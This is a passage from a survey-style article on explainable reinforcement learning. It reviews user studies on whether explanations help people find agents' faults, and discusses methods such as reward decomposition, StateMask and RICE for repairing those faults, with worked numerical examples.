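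Several of the researchers therefore propose showing less at once. Anderson and colleagues suggest explanations on demand, Huber and colleagues plan to start with a policy summary and add saliency maps only when the user asks for them, and Amitai and colleagues want users to control how much they see. People who already understand the agent could then skip the extra explanations, but the others would have to notice that they need more help, and the confidence ratings in these studies suggest that many wouldn't.

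## Do explanations help people find an agent's weaknesses?

Someone looking for a weakness may have to notice that the agent is weak, say where, and say why. Some explanations have helped with each of these tasks, but people still missed many faults and reported others that weren't there.

In a strategy game studied by Anderson and colleagues, the agent's reward bars for harming friendly units were strongly negative for many attacks on enemies, even though the trained agent seemed never to attack a friend unless it had no other option. Only 8 of the 124 participants noticed this fault, and all 8 had seen the reward bars. About half of all participants saw the bars, so if the bars made no difference, all 8 would come from that half only about once in 256 times. But roughly seven in eight of the people who saw the bars still missed the fault.

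The cause was the learning rule, Sarsa, whose estimates include the effects of the agent's random exploration during training, as in the earlier cliff example. At the end of training, the agent still made one decision in ten at random. If one of the four quarters of the map always holds a friendly fort, and hitting it loses the agent 100 points, the expected loss from exploration is 0.1 × 0.25 × 100 = 2.5 points per decision. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected losses from all later decisions add up to 2.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 22.5 points. The bar for friendly damage would therefore be at −22.5 even for an attack on an enemy, although the finished agent no longer explores and would never lose those points.

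In this example every action loses the same 22.5 points, so the agent's choices don't change and no video could reveal the fault. In the real game the fault may have affected behaviour, because an agent that expects to harm its friends later has a reason to die early. The participant who gave the best description of the agent noticed that it assigned a positive value to its own destruction. Another thought the agent was afraid of meeting a map with four friendly forts. From the bars, these people could see that something was wrong and which estimate was affected, but finding the cause required knowing how the agent had learned.

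### Reviewing decisions step by step

Researchers at Oregon State University, including some who had worked on that study, developed a procedure to help people use explanations. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted a debriefing method that the US Army devised for assessing human decisions. Participants said it helped them organise their thoughts, and they used it with explanations to show that some of the agent's predictions were false. It has seven steps:

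1. A facilitator explains the rules of the task.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen.
4. The person assessing the agent says what did happen.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened.
6. The assessor records what they learned from this decision.
7. After the last decision, the assessor draws conclusions from all of them.

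Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure in a controlled experiment. They distinguish a failure, which is a visible decision that a user finds inadequate, from a fault, which is the wrong reasoning behind it. Their 65 participants looked for faults in an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, in which two sides buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. All the participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours, but none had taken a course in AI.

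This agent plans ahead with three neural networks. One ranks actions, one predicts the state that will follow an action and the opponent's reply, and one estimates each side's chance of winning. The agent searches its 20 most promising actions and the opponent's 10 most promising replies, then searches one round further with fewer options. The explanation showed 5 of the 20 actions as a tree of predicted states, with the chance of winning for each.

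The tree contained ten faults. In one, the agent predicted that the enemy would have two units of a certain type in the next round, although the enemy's only building that made them could produce just one. In another, two nearly identical actions led to opposite predictions about who would win. The faults arose naturally in training, but the researchers exaggerated some of them because people in pilot studies rarely found the subtle ones.

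Everyone saw the same tree for the same two decisions. The review group also had to explain why the agent had acted as it did, say what they would change, and finish one branch of the tree before starting another. They could label the problems they found. The control group only described what the agent had done and then searched however they liked.

| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
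| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Average share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Average share of reports that matched a fault | 18% | 12% |

All the differences were significant, though the last only narrowly (p = 0.046). People with the review found about three times as large a share of the faults as people without it. Khanna and colleagues describe them as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio.

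The review group also spent significantly more time on both decisions, so some of the benefit may come from extra effort. The study can't separate the effects of the questions, the fixed order and the labels. Participants did better if their labels referred to the game, to counting or to the agent's reasoning, such as "battlefield counting issues", but they may have written such labels because they understood the game better. Both groups had the explanation, so the study shows that a procedure helps people use an explanation but doesn't test whether the explanation itself helps.

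Even with the review, people missed more than three quarters of the ten faults, and about 11 of their 13 reports matched none of them. Not all of these were false alarms, because participants could report anything they considered a problem, including poor strategy, and some reported the same fault several times. The researchers had also told participants that the agent would lose, so they knew it had a weakness before they started looking. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues have since added visual analytics so that people can use the procedure with agents in more complex environments (*Why did my AI agent lose?*).

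### Where does the agent need more practice?

A search tree for two decisions is small enough to check branch by branch, but a whole policy is not. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio select scenes in several ways:

- Frequency picks the states the agent visits most or least often.
- Certainty picks states where the agent nearly always takes the same action, or where it varies its actions most.
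- Value picks local minima and maxima, which are states the agent rates no higher, or no lower, than any state that can follow.
- Sequences show the likeliest path from a local minimum to a local maximum.

To measure certainty, they calculate how evenly the agent spreads its choices over N possible actions:

ξ = −Σ p ln p / ln N,

where p is the share of visits on which the agent took each action. With four actions, the result is 0 if the agent always takes the same one, 0.5 if it divides its choices equally between two, and 1 if it takes all four equally often.

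The researchers tested these summaries on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping on logs. They trained one agent with well-chosen settings and deliberately impaired two others. One, the far-sighted agent, noticed cars from so far away that it became overcautious and often ran out of time. The other, the water-avoiding agent, had received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, instead of the usual 200, and never tried to cross it.

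The analysis covered 77 people, who each saw six of the eleven kinds of summary. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds each. Participants believed they were watching human players and marked the regions where they thought each player needed more practice. Sequeira and Gervasio compared these answers with the regions where the agents died. In the table, 0 means the two patterns matched and 1 means they were as different as possible.

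| Scenes shown | Well-tuned agent | Far-sighted agent | Water-avoiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local maxima | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Local minima | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Rare states | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Common and rare states | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Scenes from local minima helped people locate the far-sighted agent's problems but made the well-tuned agent look worse than it was. Combining common and rare states worked best overall. Showing a clip of every kind worked less well and left people least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio think the variety confused people, and half of those clips showed unusual or difficult moments.

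No summary led to good answers about the water-avoiding agent, partly because the answers were compared with where the agent died, which can differ from where it needs training. The researchers say this agent mainly struggled to jump onto the logs. Yet it never died in the river in 2,000 test games, because it stayed on the bank until a car hit it or time ran out. A participant who correctly marked the river would therefore have moved the answers further from the pattern of deaths.

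### Dangers that importance scores miss

State importance comes from the agent's own Q-values, so HIGHLIGHTS can only find dangers that the agent has learned about. Suppose a car can brake or keep going, and these are the values:

| Action | Agent's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 5.0 | 5 |
| Keep going | 4.9 | −100 |

The true gap is 105, but the state's importance score is 0.1. If the summary has room for five clips and at least five other states score 2 or more, the program leaves this one out. With only two actions, the best-minus-worst and best-minus-second-best formulas give the same score, so switching between them doesn't help.

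Adding the state by hand might not help either. The agent would brake, and viewers would see an ordinary, safe decision. Reward bars come from the same estimates, so they would show two almost equal totals. Yet if some irrelevant change in the scene lowered the agent's estimate for braking by 0.2, the agent would keep going, with disastrous results.

The exploration fault would escape this measure too. Subtracting 22.5 points from every action leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

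Frequency scores avoid this problem because they depend on how often the agent visits a state instead of on values. But they would select the braking scene only if the agent met it unusually often or unusually rarely.

### Showing where two agents disagree

Another way to find such states is to compare the agent with a different one. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) developed DISAGREEMENTS to help people choose between agents. Separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries can hide the differences between two good agents, because both may treat the same states as important and act alike in them.

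The program runs the game with one agent, the leader, and checks what action the other would take in each state. When their choices differ, the second agent follows its own policy for a few steps while the program records the result. The program then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader. After ten games, the agents swap roles.

Some disagreements don't matter, since two cars may overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place. The program therefore scores a disagreement by the difference in value between the ends of the two paths, much as COViz later did for a single agent. Here a state's value is the sum of both agents' estimates, each rescaled from 0 to 1. If the agents rate the end of the leader's path at 0.9 and 0.8 and the end of the other path at 0.3 and 0.4, the score is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0. Viewers see both paths in the same clip.

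In the first experiment, 74 people chose the better of two Frogger agents. They did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS for all three pairs of agents. With HIGHLIGHTS, some people thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog leaping back and forth between logs. The correct answer for one pair is doubtful, because the two weaker agents averaged 55,000 and 50,000 points over only ten games.

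The second experiment asked 45 people which of two driving agents showed a certain trait more strongly. DISAGREEMENTS led to significantly better answers for one pair of agents, mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one agent happened to show that agent only in the bottom lane. For another pair, DISAGREEMENTS did somewhat worse on one question. A car that valued a clear lane met no traffic in the selected clips and drove fast, so it appeared to put less weight on keeping its distance. People were no more confident or satisfied with one method than with the other in either experiment.

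In the braking example, if a second agent kept going, the disagreement would reveal the state even though the first agent's estimates were almost equal. But the ranking still uses the agents' own values, so the scene would score highly only if those values reflected how badly the second path ended. If both agents made the same choice, there would be no disagreement to show, and agents that learned from similar experience may well share the same mistakes.

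### Letting people search for a fault

If people can choose the scenes themselves, the selection no longer depends on Q-values. The clip-search tool described earlier, from *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), translates a user's description of a scene into a logical formula. The description can cover how a clip starts and ends, and also what happens in between. In a test with laypeople, about 90 per cent answered correctly on four of six questions about such descriptions. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or misunderstanding the condition on the middle of the clip.

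A second study tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find a hidden fault. A car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then tried to crash into other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning watched two videos of the fault, guessed what triggered it, and then checked their guesses. Eight used ASQ-IT, and the other five could look through 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips.

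Four of the five people in the HIGHLIGHTS group included the exact trigger among their first guesses, compared with two of the eight in the ASQ-IT group. After checking, only one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users gave the exact trigger as their answer, compared with four of the eight ASQ-IT users. Average scores fell from 2.0 to 1.4 out of 3 with HIGHLIGHTS and rose from 1.0 to 1.88 with ASQ-IT.

If the tools made no difference, a split at least this favourable to ASQ-IT would occur about 32 per cent of the time. People's behaviour while checking is more informative than their scores. ASQ-IT users could ask for clips where the car was above another in lane 2, then for clips with the same position in other lanes, and see which contained crashes. HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a relevant clip to appear, and three of them replaced the correct answer with a more general one. However, ASQ-IT's first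 developer interviewed everyone during the task, which may have influenced how they searched.

Searching also works only if the user already suspects a fault and the recording contains it. One participant tried to challenge the car with a difficult manoeuvre, but the tool could only return clips of the car already doing what the query described. If the car in the braking example had always braked, a search for collisions would have found nothing.

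### Checking values outside the agent

A developer can use a simulator to collect evidence that the recordings lack. They can restart the simulator in the same state, force each action in turn, let the agent continue from there, and average the rewards it actually receives. In the braking example, this would give values near 5 and −100, and the state would move to the top of the summary.

Doing this everywhere takes a lot of computation. For the 160,000 driving decisions mentioned earlier, trying each of five actions 20 times would take 16 million runs. Testing a random sample, or actions the agent rarely tried in training, may be more practical. A separate predictor takes less computation to use once trained, but its training needs enough examples of the actions the agent avoids. The taxi explainers of Ruggeri and colleagues made their largest errors on those actions.

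An accurate value estimate reveals a danger only if the reward function penalises it. The Crafter agent lost no points for dying in lava, so a perfect estimate of its reward would not have marked lava as dangerous. Developers also need to count deaths and crashes directly. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest showing such performance figures beside the clips, so that viewers don't have to judge an agent's overall ability from a few scenes.

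### Explaining why the agent failed

People who know where an agent fails may still not know why. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh and colleagues) addresses this problem for agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The user names the action they expected, and the world model predicts where it would have led. A second network, trained on the same experience in reverse, works backwards from that outcome to a state in which the agent would have chosen that action. The user sees this state as an image and can compare it with the actual state.

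Their user study used an agent that makes coffee from odd ingredients in a game world. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. All participants saw a video and four snapshots of the agent's attempt, and the explanation group also saw images of what the agent had expected at each snapshot. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Seeing the images of what the agent had expected significantly improved people's understanding of the failures.

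This is good evidence that people can use such images, but the task suited the images. Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained the agent on a fixed layout, so the expected scene showed that layout and participants could look for differences from the actual scene. If an agent fails because of a badly chosen reward, like the water-avoiding frog, the expected and actual scenes might match, and comparing them would not reveal the flaw.

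### False alarms and misplaced trust

People who saw the images also reported more trust, even though the agent had failed or worked inefficiently in every scenario they watched. If they trusted the agent more, the explanation may have given them too favourable a view of it. But the questionnaire also asked about "the tool", so they may have been rating the error reports, which had become more useful. A clearer test would ask people when they would let the agent act without supervision and compare their answers with the situations in which it succeeds.

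People's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether they have understood an agent. In the 2025 goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues, people answered correctly only 53 per cent of the time even with the best of four explanations. Their confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy, and most of their ratings of the explanations did not correlate with accuracy. Searching for evidence doesn't always correct misplaced confidence. Six of the eight people who used ASQ-IT adjusted their confidence sensibly, but one became surer of a partly wrong answer after looking for clips that supported it.

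Few of these experiments can measure how often explanations cause false alarms, because participants usually knew that the agent had a fault. The Frogger study is an exception, and some of its summaries made a good agent seem to need more practice than it did. False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 agents have a serious fault, and people given an explanation flag 60 per cent of the faulty agents but also 30 per cent of the sound ones. They would flag 6 faulty agents and 27 sound ones, so only 18 per cent of the agents they flagged would be faulty.

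## Can a weakness that an explanation reveals be repaired?

Repairing a weakness requires deciding what to change, such as the agent's inputs, its reward or the situations it practises in, and then retraining the agent. In some studies a person reads the explanation and chooses the change, while in others an algorithm uses the explanation directly. Both approaches have improved agents, but extra training alone often improves an agent too, so only some of the experiments show that the explanation caused the improvement.

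Milani and colleagues argue that reward decomposition alone doesn't give developers enough to act on. They suggest linking each component's estimates to the training experiences that shaped them, so a developer could see which experiences to remove. MacGlashan and colleagues instead compared the component values with what the agent did and the rewards it received, and used the differences to decide what to change.

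### Component values for continuous actions

Their agent, SAC-D, is a version of soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method for continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. The critic estimates a value for each reward component, and the actor learns from the weighted sum of these values. SAC also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, and SAC-D treats this bonus as one more reward component.

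SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because an actor that seeks high estimates tends to exploit errors that make them too high. When the critics estimate several components, taking the lower value of each component separately can give a total below both critics' totals. Suppose one critic estimates 5 and −3 for two components, a total of 2, and the other estimates 4 and −1, a total of 3. The lower values are 4 and −3, which total 1. SAC-D instead takes both values from the critic with the lower total, which keeps the total at 2.

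Learning many values in one network causes another problem, because a large error in one component can change the shared weights in ways that harm the others. MacGlashan and colleagues reduced these conflicts with CAGrad, an existing method for training a network on several tasks at once. Across eight simulated control tasks, SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than ordinary SAC, while a version with neither change scored significantly lower. But CAGrad made training much slower. On one task, SAC completed 174 training steps per second, SAC-D completed 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad completed 26.

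### Measuring a reward's influence on the action

A component can have a large value without affecting the agent's choice, like the right-lane component in the earlier highway example. The influence metric measures how much the action would change without a given component. Ideally, a designer would train another agent without the component and compare the two agents' actions, but this would take a full training run for each component. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore compare one small improvement to the action with and without it:

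I_i(s) = λ ‖ ∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, a) ‖.

Here a is the agent's current action, Q is the weighted total, Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, and λ is the size of the improvement step. The gradient ∇ₐ gives the direction in which changing the action raises the value fastest, and how steeply the value rises. The double bars stand for length. Since the two totals differ only by component i, the influence equals λ times the steepness of that component's weighted value.

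For example, suppose a walking robot can push a little harder with one leg. This raises the forward component at a rate of 3, lowers the falling component at a rate of 1, and leaves a third component unchanged at 40. Dividing the size of each rate by the total gives influences of 75, 25 and 0 per cent, so the third component has no influence even though it is the largest.

These percentages can mislead when the agent already acts well. If the current action is the best one and isn't at the limit of what the robot can do, the components' effects cancel out, so no component can have more than half of the total influence. With only two components, each has exactly half, even if one has a much larger weight.

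MacGlashan and colleagues plotted the influence of each reward component in Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a simulation in which a two-legged robot crosses ground with obstacles and pits. In one run, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling, except at two points, when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it got stuck. The researchers inferred that the stuck robot favored standing still over falling. In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found a similar pattern with their minimal sufficient explanations.

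### Three repairs by the designers

In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues compared each component's estimate with the reward the agent went on to collect. Most estimates matched, but the one for a successful landing stayed flat after touchdown when it should have risen. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 is worth about 82 when it is 20 steps away and 99 when it is one step away, but the critic could not distinguish these moments because the agent's observations don't change during the wait.

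The researchers added an input for the number of steps since the lander stopped moving. To test it, they recorded 2,000 runs of an agent trained without this input and trained two networks to predict the landing reward, one with the new input and one without. Over the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings, the typical error was 1.05 with the input and 5.61 without it, and the correlation with the true values was 0.996 with it and 0.521 without. The input improved the forecasts, but both networks made forecasts for the same agent, so the test doesn't show that the input leads to better landings.

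The same task has a penalty for crashing, which can only be negative or zero. Once the agent had learned to land, the critic's estimate for this penalty often rose above zero. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore capped the learning target:

y = min(0, r + γQ_crash(s′, a′)).

If the reward r is 0 and the next estimate is wrongly 2, the ordinary target would be 1.98, but the capped target is 0. The researchers also added a training penalty equal to half of any positive estimate. The estimates then stayed negative, which made them easier to interpret, but the agent learned to land no better than before. A negative estimate can also still be far off, since −1 satisfies the constraint even if the true value is −50. The fault was most pronounced when the researchers cut the agent's memory of past steps from a million to 20,000, the setting they used for the published comparison.

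The third repair changed the agent's behaviour. A walker that moves at random falls far more often than it makes progress, so early in training the falling penalty had more influence than the forward reward, and the critic predicted almost no forward reward. The researchers concluded that the penalty was keeping the robot from exploring, so it stood still. They started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1.

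Over ten training runs, walkers with the changing weight moved significantly further forward during the first 200,000 updates than walkers with a constant weight. However, SAC-D eventually learns a good policy for this task without the repair, so the repair only sped up learning. The schedule may also be hard to reproduce, because the published formula and settings would raise the weight above 0.99 within 10,000 updates, whereas the paper describes a rise over about a million.

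In all three cases, the researchers who had developed the method read the component values themselves, on well-known test tasks. The constant-weight walkers are a proper control for the effect of the schedule. But the experiments didn't compare these researchers with designers who lacked the component values, so they can't show whether the values made the right change easier to find. A designer who knew the simulator's code, for example, might have discovered the delayed landing reward without them.

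### Why component values don't predict the retrained agent

Component values are forecasts for the present policy. As MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show what to expect once a designer changes the weights and the agent adapts. Suppose a walker has three possible policies:

| Policy | Forward component | Falling component | Total with a falling weight of 1 | Total with a falling weight of 0.5 |
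|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk carefully | 6 | −2 | 4 | 5 |
| Run | 10 | −8 | 2 | 6 |

With a weight of 1 on falling, the agent walks carefully, and the designer sees component values of 6 and −2. To get more speed, the designer halves this weight. This raises the total for the present policy only from 4 to 5, so the change looks small. But after retraining, the agent runs, and its falling component is four times as bad. The designer couldn't have predicted this from the values for careful walking. Values for other actions wouldn't have helped either, because each Q-value assumes that the agent returns to its present policy after a single different action.

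This objection matters most for lasting changes to the reward. The new landing input and the limit on the crash estimate left the reward unchanged, so the researchers could compare the new estimates directly with the reward the agent collected. The walker's reward weight changed but ended at its original value, so the finished agent pursued the original goal. A designer who changes a weight permanently has to retrain the agent and examine it again.

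### Finding the steps that decide a game

Other researchers have automated the repair. Their methods look for the time steps that decided a game, then change the agent's actions at those steps or train the agent further.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, trained a model to predict the result of a game from its recorded states and actions. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, first encodes the game. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that expects similar inputs to have similar outputs, then gives each step a number f, based partly on how the steps resemble each other within and across games. The predicted result is a weighted sum,

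predicted result = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T,

where T is the number of steps, and a larger weight w marks a more important step. The method needs only recordings of the agent, not its Q-values or its network.

To repair an agent, the program works through games that it lost:

1. It finds the five consecutive steps with the greatest importance.
2. It replays the game up to that point and tries random actions there, repeating this ten times.
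3. If a replay ends in a win, it stores the states and the random actions in a table.
4. In later games, the agent uses the stored action when it meets a stored state, and follows its old policy otherwise.

The agent's network stays the same. Its win rate rose by 2.75 percentage points in Pong, by 2.91 in a game where a simulated runner must get past a blocker, and by 1.21 in a penalty shoot-out between two robots. When the steps came from another explanation method, the win rate in Pong fell by 3.66 points, so such a table can also make an agent worse. The main comparison covered five explanation methods but no random choice of steps, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from explanation.

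Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, later tried the same kind of table with EDGE's explanations and found no improvement in either the runner game or the shoot-out. Their own method measures importance by interfering with the agent. At each step, a second network, the mask network, decides whether the agent acts normally or takes a random action. The researchers train it to minimise

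| η(masked agent) − η(original agent) |,

where η is the expected total reward, while requiring it to randomise at least a certain share of steps. It therefore learns to interfere only where this makes little difference. The more likely it is to leave the agent alone at a step, the more important the step. In Pong, the agent can move at random while the ball flies towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach its own paddle.

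Because StateMask uses the rewards that follow from random actions, it can find some dangers that the agent's Q-values miss. In the earlier braking example, the agent gave almost the same value to braking and to driving on. Random actions would sometimes cause a crash, so the mask network would learn not to randomize the action at that step. However, Cheng and colleagues note that the method may miss important steps whose effects on the final reward cancel out.

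They tested the choice of steps by randomising the agent's actions in the most important stretch of a game and measuring the change in reward. The fidelity score is

log(d / d_max) − log(l / L),

where d is the average change in reward, d_max the largest possible change, l the length of the stretch and L the length of the game. If randomising a tenth of the game changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or about 1.6. StateMask had the highest scores in all ten test tasks. A high score means that the steps matter to the result, but not that the agent did anything wrong there.

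To repair an agent, Cheng and colleagues replay a game to the start of its most important stretch and continue training from there. This raised the win rates of well-trained agents by 0.47 to 2.47 percentage points in six games. Half-trained agents improved much more. In the board game Breakthrough, their win rate rose by 69.0 points when StateMask chose the important steps, and by 65.8 to 68.8 points when three other methods chose them. Because these gains are so similar, most of the improvement probably comes from the extra training. We can't tell exactly how much, because the experiment had no agent that simply continued training.

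The repair was automatic. In a separate survey, 41 people watched videos with the important steps highlighted and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition, but they did not use the explanations to repair an agent. StateMask was chosen by 71 per cent of them for a near-optimal agent and 59 per cent for a weaker one.

### What explanations add to extra training

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, included the missing comparisons. Much the same team had found that practising only from critical states could make an agent overfit, meaning that it adapts too closely to those states and does worse elsewhere. RICE therefore mixes critical states with ordinary starting positions:

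1. With a set probability, the program runs the old policy, finds the most critical state with a mask network, and restarts the simulator there. Otherwise the run begins normally.
2. The agent plays on and receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.
3. The program updates the policy with PPO and repeats the process.

The bonus depends on two networks. One, f, has fixed random weights, and the other, f̂, learns to predict its output. The agent trains on the reward

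R + λ ‖ f(s′) − f̂(s′) ‖²,

where R is the task reward, s′ is the new state and λ sets the size of the bonus. The prediction error is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the agent visits them more often. Starting a quarter or half of the runs from critical states worked best.

The researchers tested RICE on four simulated robots and on four applications, which included cryptocurrency mining, network defence and driving. They compared it with ordinary PPO training at a lower learning rate, with StateMask's repair, and with a version of RICE that restarted from randomly chosen visited states. These are the average final rewards for five of the tasks, where higher is better:

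| Task | Before | Ordinary training | StateMask's repair | RICE with random states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |

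RICE had the highest average in all eight tasks, but the explanation's contribution varied widely between them. In the four robot tasks, ordinary training alone achieved between 76 and 95 per cent of RICE's gain. In the other four, it achieved less than half.

The version with random states is the best control, because it differs from RICE only in how it chooses the states. In Hopper, the two differed by 15 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either result. The explanation clearly mattered in driving and network defence, and in network defence, practising from random states made the agent worse. The explanation may matter less in Hopper because a running robot repeats the same movements, so most states are about equally useful for practice, while a drive may depend on a few decisions.

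RICE also simplifies the training of the mask network, cutting training time by about 17 per cent. The simplification assumes that, in every state, a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. This may be false exactly where the agent makes a serious mistake. *StateMask* had tested a similar shortcut and found that it gave less faithful explanations for weak agents, because the mask network could win by replacing an agent's mistakes with random actions. In RICE's tests, however, the simplified version was about as faithful as StateMask and led to almost the same rewards after retraining.

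The method also needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, and an agent that already reaches most of the states a good policy would visit. If the agent never gets near the goal, there are no useful critical states to find. Practising from a critical state also brings little benefit if the agent already takes the best action there.

### Looking for mistakes instead of important moments

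Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, object that critical states don't explain why an agent falls short. They look for misleading actions, which are those that are worse than the best alternative. The misleading level of an action is

l(s, a) = maxₐ′ Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the state. If the agent takes an action worth 3 when the best is worth 10, the level is 7. If it takes the action worth 10, the level is 0, however much is at stake. An agent that always takes the action with its highest estimate would have a level of 0 everywhere according to its own Q-values. Liu and Zhu avoid this by training a policy to imitate the agent and learning new Q-values for it from fresh runs in the environment.

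They also infer a reward function for which the agent's behaviour would be optimal, and compare it with the true one. If a drone keeps missing its goal, for example, the inferred reward may be high somewhere else. The retraining then uses both explanations. It limits how often the agent may take the most misleading actions, and it replaces the true reward r with

r + θ(r − r̂),

where r̂ is the inferred reward and θ is a learned factor that can differ for each state and action. If the true reward is 1, the inferred one 0.2 and θ is 0.5, the agent trains with a reward of 1.4.

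The algorithm chooses θ according to how much true reward the retrained policy earns. This avoids the main weakness of reading component values, because the algorithm evaluates each change by the resulting policy. In tests with simulated robots, the method outperformed existing methods. No person has to read either explanation. Liu and Zhu point out that people can make sense of an inferred reward function only when the task has few dimensions.

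*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to choose the critical states, which avoids training a mask network. The prompt describes the task, including details such as where the ball must be for a round of Pong to end, and the model must give a reason for each state it picks. A developer can read these reasons, but a plausible reason doesn't prove that a state was decisive. Randomising the agent's action in that state would be a better test.

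Some recent methods use explanations from the start of training. *Explain to Gain* (Quintana-Amate, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) builds measures from explainable reinforcement learning into training. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends StateMask to several agents that learn together. Each agent has its own mask network and shares with the others the states in which it has already tried random actions, so they can explore elsewhere. In tests that included driving and football, these agents learned faster than those trained with earlier methods, and the explanations were more faithful.

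The main training objective in *MAGIC-MASK* is a weak guide to importance, because it only pushes the mask network's average output towards 0.5. A network that always outputs 0.5 would meet this objective perfectly, but the method's rule would then make every action random. The method therefore depends on additional terms that preserve the agent's reward. Its results also come from agents that learn with masks from the beginning, so they don't show that it can repair an already trained agent.

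### Repairs guided by people

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes such automated methods from those in which people point out poor actions or critical states, then demonstrate something better or adjust the reward. Cheng and colleagues give two examples, from Guan's and van Waveren's research groups. When the agent fails, a person, not necessarily an expert, says what it should have done or must not do, and the agent is retrained to follow this advice at those steps. This takes a lot of the person's time and is difficult when there are many possible actions.

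*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that lets people correct an agent's reward. Users give feedback on the agent's behaviour during training and can explain what they object to. The method turns this into an additional reward signal for the next round and uses the explanations to reduce the amount of feedback needed. It corrected faulty reward functions in three test environments. Because users see the agent again after each change, they can notice if a correction has caused a new problem.

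In these methods, people explain their judgement to the training algorithm without first reading an explanation of the agent, so the results can't show whether reward bars or policy summaries would help them make better corrections. The Crafter study by Naderi and colleagues comes closer to showing whether explanations help. The critic's estimates suggested why the agent walked into lava, and an extra penalty for dying stopped it from ending games this way. But someone who had only counted the deaths might have tried the same penalty.

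In a direct test, researchers would give the same faulty agent to two groups of designers and show an explanation to only one group. Each designer could then change the reward and retrain the agent with the same amount of computation. The researchers would need to compare the results on a separate measure of the intended behaviour, such as the number of crashes, because the designers' own rewards would differ.
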